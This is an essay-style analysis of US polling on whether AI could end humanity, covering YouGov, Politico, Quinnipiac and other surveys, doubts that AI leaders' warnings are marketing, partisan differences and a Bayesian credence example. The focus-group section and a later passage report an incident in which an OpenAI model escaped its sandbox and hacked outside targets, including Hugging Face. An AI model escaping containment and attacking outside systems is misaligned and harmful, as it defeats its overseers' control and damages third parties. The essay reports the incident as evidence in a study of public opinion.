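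The marketing theory can explain Hubinger's high estimate of the danger, which implies that Anthropic's technology is powerful. It is worse at explaining his admission that the company had no plan, because that undermines Anthropic's main selling point, that it is the careful developer. The theory fits Coxon even less well, because he had left the company and was accusing it of recklessness. He may have had other motives, such as wanting attention or a new career as a critic, but a departing employee has less to gain from Anthropic's share price than its managers do.

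A few days later, Amodei published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Musk and Altman endorsed it. A slowdown could benefit companies that are already ahead, but it could also hurt them badly. In September, nobody outside the companies could tell whether they would carry it out.

### One question, asked repeatedly

The longest series on belief in the danger comes from YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will wipe out humanity. It first asked in early April 2023, in a survey of 20,810 adults, just after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

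Some people objected that the earlier question had frightened respondents, so YouGov ran a second poll. The result was the same even though this poll mentioned human extinction first, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people say that AI could not end humanity.

| Date of YouGov poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
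| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

The 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs and the 2025 figures from YouGov (2025). The 10-point decline after April 2023 is too large to be sampling error, while the later rise barely exceeds it. OpenAI's boardroom dispute and the revelation of its exit agreements both happened during the decline. But the first polls followed the release of ChatGPT and a widely reported open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so concern may have started unusually high. Gallup also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, which suggests a broader change of mood.

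People readily express concern about extinction in surveys. In April 2023, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Slightly fewer people said they were concerned about human extinction from any cause (43%) than about extinction from AI, which is illogical because "any cause" includes AI. Naming a specific cause apparently makes the danger easier to imagine.

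In the same poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the concern. Age may account for part of the gap, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 64.

### Polls that can't be joined into a trend

Other pollsters have asked about AI and extinction in different words. Android Central reports a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken days after Coxon resigned. The most recent is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

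| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | It is somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity" | 53% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% |

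The polls asked different questions, which is a much likelier explanation for these figures than belief halving in eight months and then more than doubling in three. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. The Argument also polled registered voters instead of all adults.

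So none of these polls shows whether the September episode changed belief in the danger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that doesn't show a change either. Quinnipiac did repeat a related question. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. A person could become more afraid of extinction without changing that answer, but the result is a reason to doubt that the episode greatly changed opinion about AI in general.

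In Politico's poll, 17% of Americans said it was "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. Insiders Hinton and Musk put the risk lower, at no more than 20%. The poll respondents may have been expressing alarm rather than estimating a probability, or answering only whether AI *could* do it.

Few people treat the danger as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% named AI and also thought extinction was likely, while 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. The poll took place three months before Coxon's resignation.

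### Whether people who distrust the companies doubt the danger

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who have none, yet 73% are concerned about AI threatening human survival. If people believed in the danger only because these leaders warned of it, we would expect far fewer to be concerned.

The shares of Americans who distrust the leaders and who are concerned about the danger add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must be in both groups. This means at least 64% of those who distrust the leaders are concerned, so most people who distrust AI companies do not dismiss the risk.

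The Quinnipiac poll doesn't show whether distrust and belief rise together. If the two were unrelated, 54% of Americans would be both distrustful and concerned, but the true share could be higher or lower. To find out, Quinnipiac would need to compare concern among people who trust the leaders with concern among people who don't. Lower concern among the distrustful would support the view that the marketing charge weakens belief. If their concern is higher, they may be reasoning that a dangerous technology is worse in untrustworthy hands.

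Politico asked more directly about the leaders' motives. About half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% said the warnings were marketing. Together with Quinnipiac's results, this suggests many people think the leaders are sincere but don't trust them. These views are compatible, since someone can honestly fear a technology and still be too ambitious to stop building it.

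Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes from these figures that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying". Many people may have reached the same opinion without being persuaded by those leaders. If 63% see at least a moderate risk and only half think the leaders are sincere, at least 13% see the risk but don't say the leaders are sincere. In April 2023, a month before the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, 46% were already concerned about extinction.

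The 26% who see the warnings as marketing still far outnumber the Americans who could connect the FTX scandal with AI risk. If the charge lowered each one's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, the national average would fall by about 5 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of them would have dismissed the danger anyway and call the warnings marketing for that reason.

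Evidence from other surveys is weaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, in which 42% thought that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought that they do. YouGov found that between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who distrust AI to give accurate information rose from 43% to 50%, while concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43%. Distrust and fear rose together, but the distrust was of the technology, which gives people a reason to think AI is dangerous whatever they think of those who sell it.

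### Quoting the leaders and describing an incident

Focus groups offer some evidence on whether people find company leaders persuasive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of research, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

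The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the three men's warnings with an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made the message work with both liberals and conservatives.

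The source model would predict this. Conservatives who distrust Altman have little reason to accept his warning, but they don't need to trust him to believe that another company was hacked.

The design can't isolate that explanation, though, because Engagious rewrote other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious didn't randomly assign participants to the two scripts, and the news had moved on between the rounds. The summary gives no scores or participant numbers. Engagious was also looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, so it had reason to notice success. A proper test would give randomly chosen groups scripts that differed only in whether they quoted the leaders or described the incident.

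In July, participants supported six specific measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents and to have a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Lower belief in catastrophe may therefore not reduce support for such measures.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested a larger sample but asked a different question. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find messages that would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second-lowest in most groups.

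This doesn't show that people disbelieve the danger. A voter may think extinction quite possible and still find a message about her children's safety more likely to make her sign a petition. The method also only compares messages with each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could be persuasive. The result fits The Argument's finding that voters who think extinction likely seldom rank AI as a top issue. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk, but that was ten months before Coxon's resignation.

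### Republicans and Democrats

Belief in AI risk has not split along party lines the way belief in climate change has. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the two in a single poll where people chose up to three likely causes of human extinction.

| Likely cause of extinction, August 2025 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming or climate change | 56% | 12% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 12% | 18% |

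Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose AI, perhaps because so many Democrats used one of their choices on the climate. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. In Politico's September poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The two groups were equally likely to say that destruction was almost certain.

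The parties disagree more about what to do. In Politico's poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same pattern in a survey from June and July. Democrats were only slightly more likely than Republicans to expect AI's effect on the country to be negative (41% against 36%). Majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but Democrats were much more likely to think so (80% against 58%).

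If Brulle and colleagues are right that cues from political leaders drove concern about the climate, Trump could open a similar gap between the parties over AI. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". That was the middle day of Politico's interviews, so many of his supporters would not yet have heard him. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) still reported concern in both parties about the speed of development. Overall, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

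Trump's message to his supporters has since become less consistent. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed any robust regulation. A Republican who follows the president closely could conclude that the danger is imaginary, or that it is real but other countries should not regulate it. Repeating Politico's poll question would show whether his voters have moved away from the 60%.

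### How much of the case depends on the companies

Politicians and columnists who want AI regulated often rely on the companies' own words. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, argued that "the very people building this technology" admit the threat. A conservative columnist in TheBlaze observed that both left and right distrust the institutions building AI, then cited Musk's and Amodei's estimates as reasons for alarm. A person can consistently distrust a company and take seriously an admission against its interest, but anyone who thinks the warnings are marketing can't also use them as evidence.

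The strike-out test removes them but leaves other sources of concern. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, has spent his career mainly in universities. Most of the AI experts surveyed in 2025 also thought that catastrophic risks deserved researchers' concern. These sources aren't fully independent of the companies, because researchers move between universities and industry. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in the same week that Coxon resigned. He has written that building superintelligence without better ways to align it would probably mean permanently losing control of it.

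Evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face hack depends less on anyone's opinion. The victim can confirm a break-in, though outsiders may need the developer's records to learn what the model was trying to do. The hack shows that a model can get out of an environment meant to contain it, but the argument that AI could cause human extinction also depends on predictions about much more capable systems. Engagious's participants may have been too quick to treat one hack as proof of that risk.

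Suppose a man's prior for an AI catastrophe is 0.10. He gives the companies' warnings a likelihood ratio of 2, independent researchers' warnings 3, and the incidents 2. If these lines of evidence are independent, his credence should be 0.57. If he decides the companies' warnings are worthless, it should fall to 0.40. If he also discards the incidents, because he thinks the companies exaggerate how capable their models are, it should fall to 0.25.

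Many people have less evidence from other sources. Coxon's post had over 110 million views, while most of Engagious's participants had never heard of the Hugging Face hack. Someone who starts from the same prior of 0.10 and has heard only from people at AI companies would have a credence of 0.18, and should return to 0.10 if he decides that they spoke out of self-interest.
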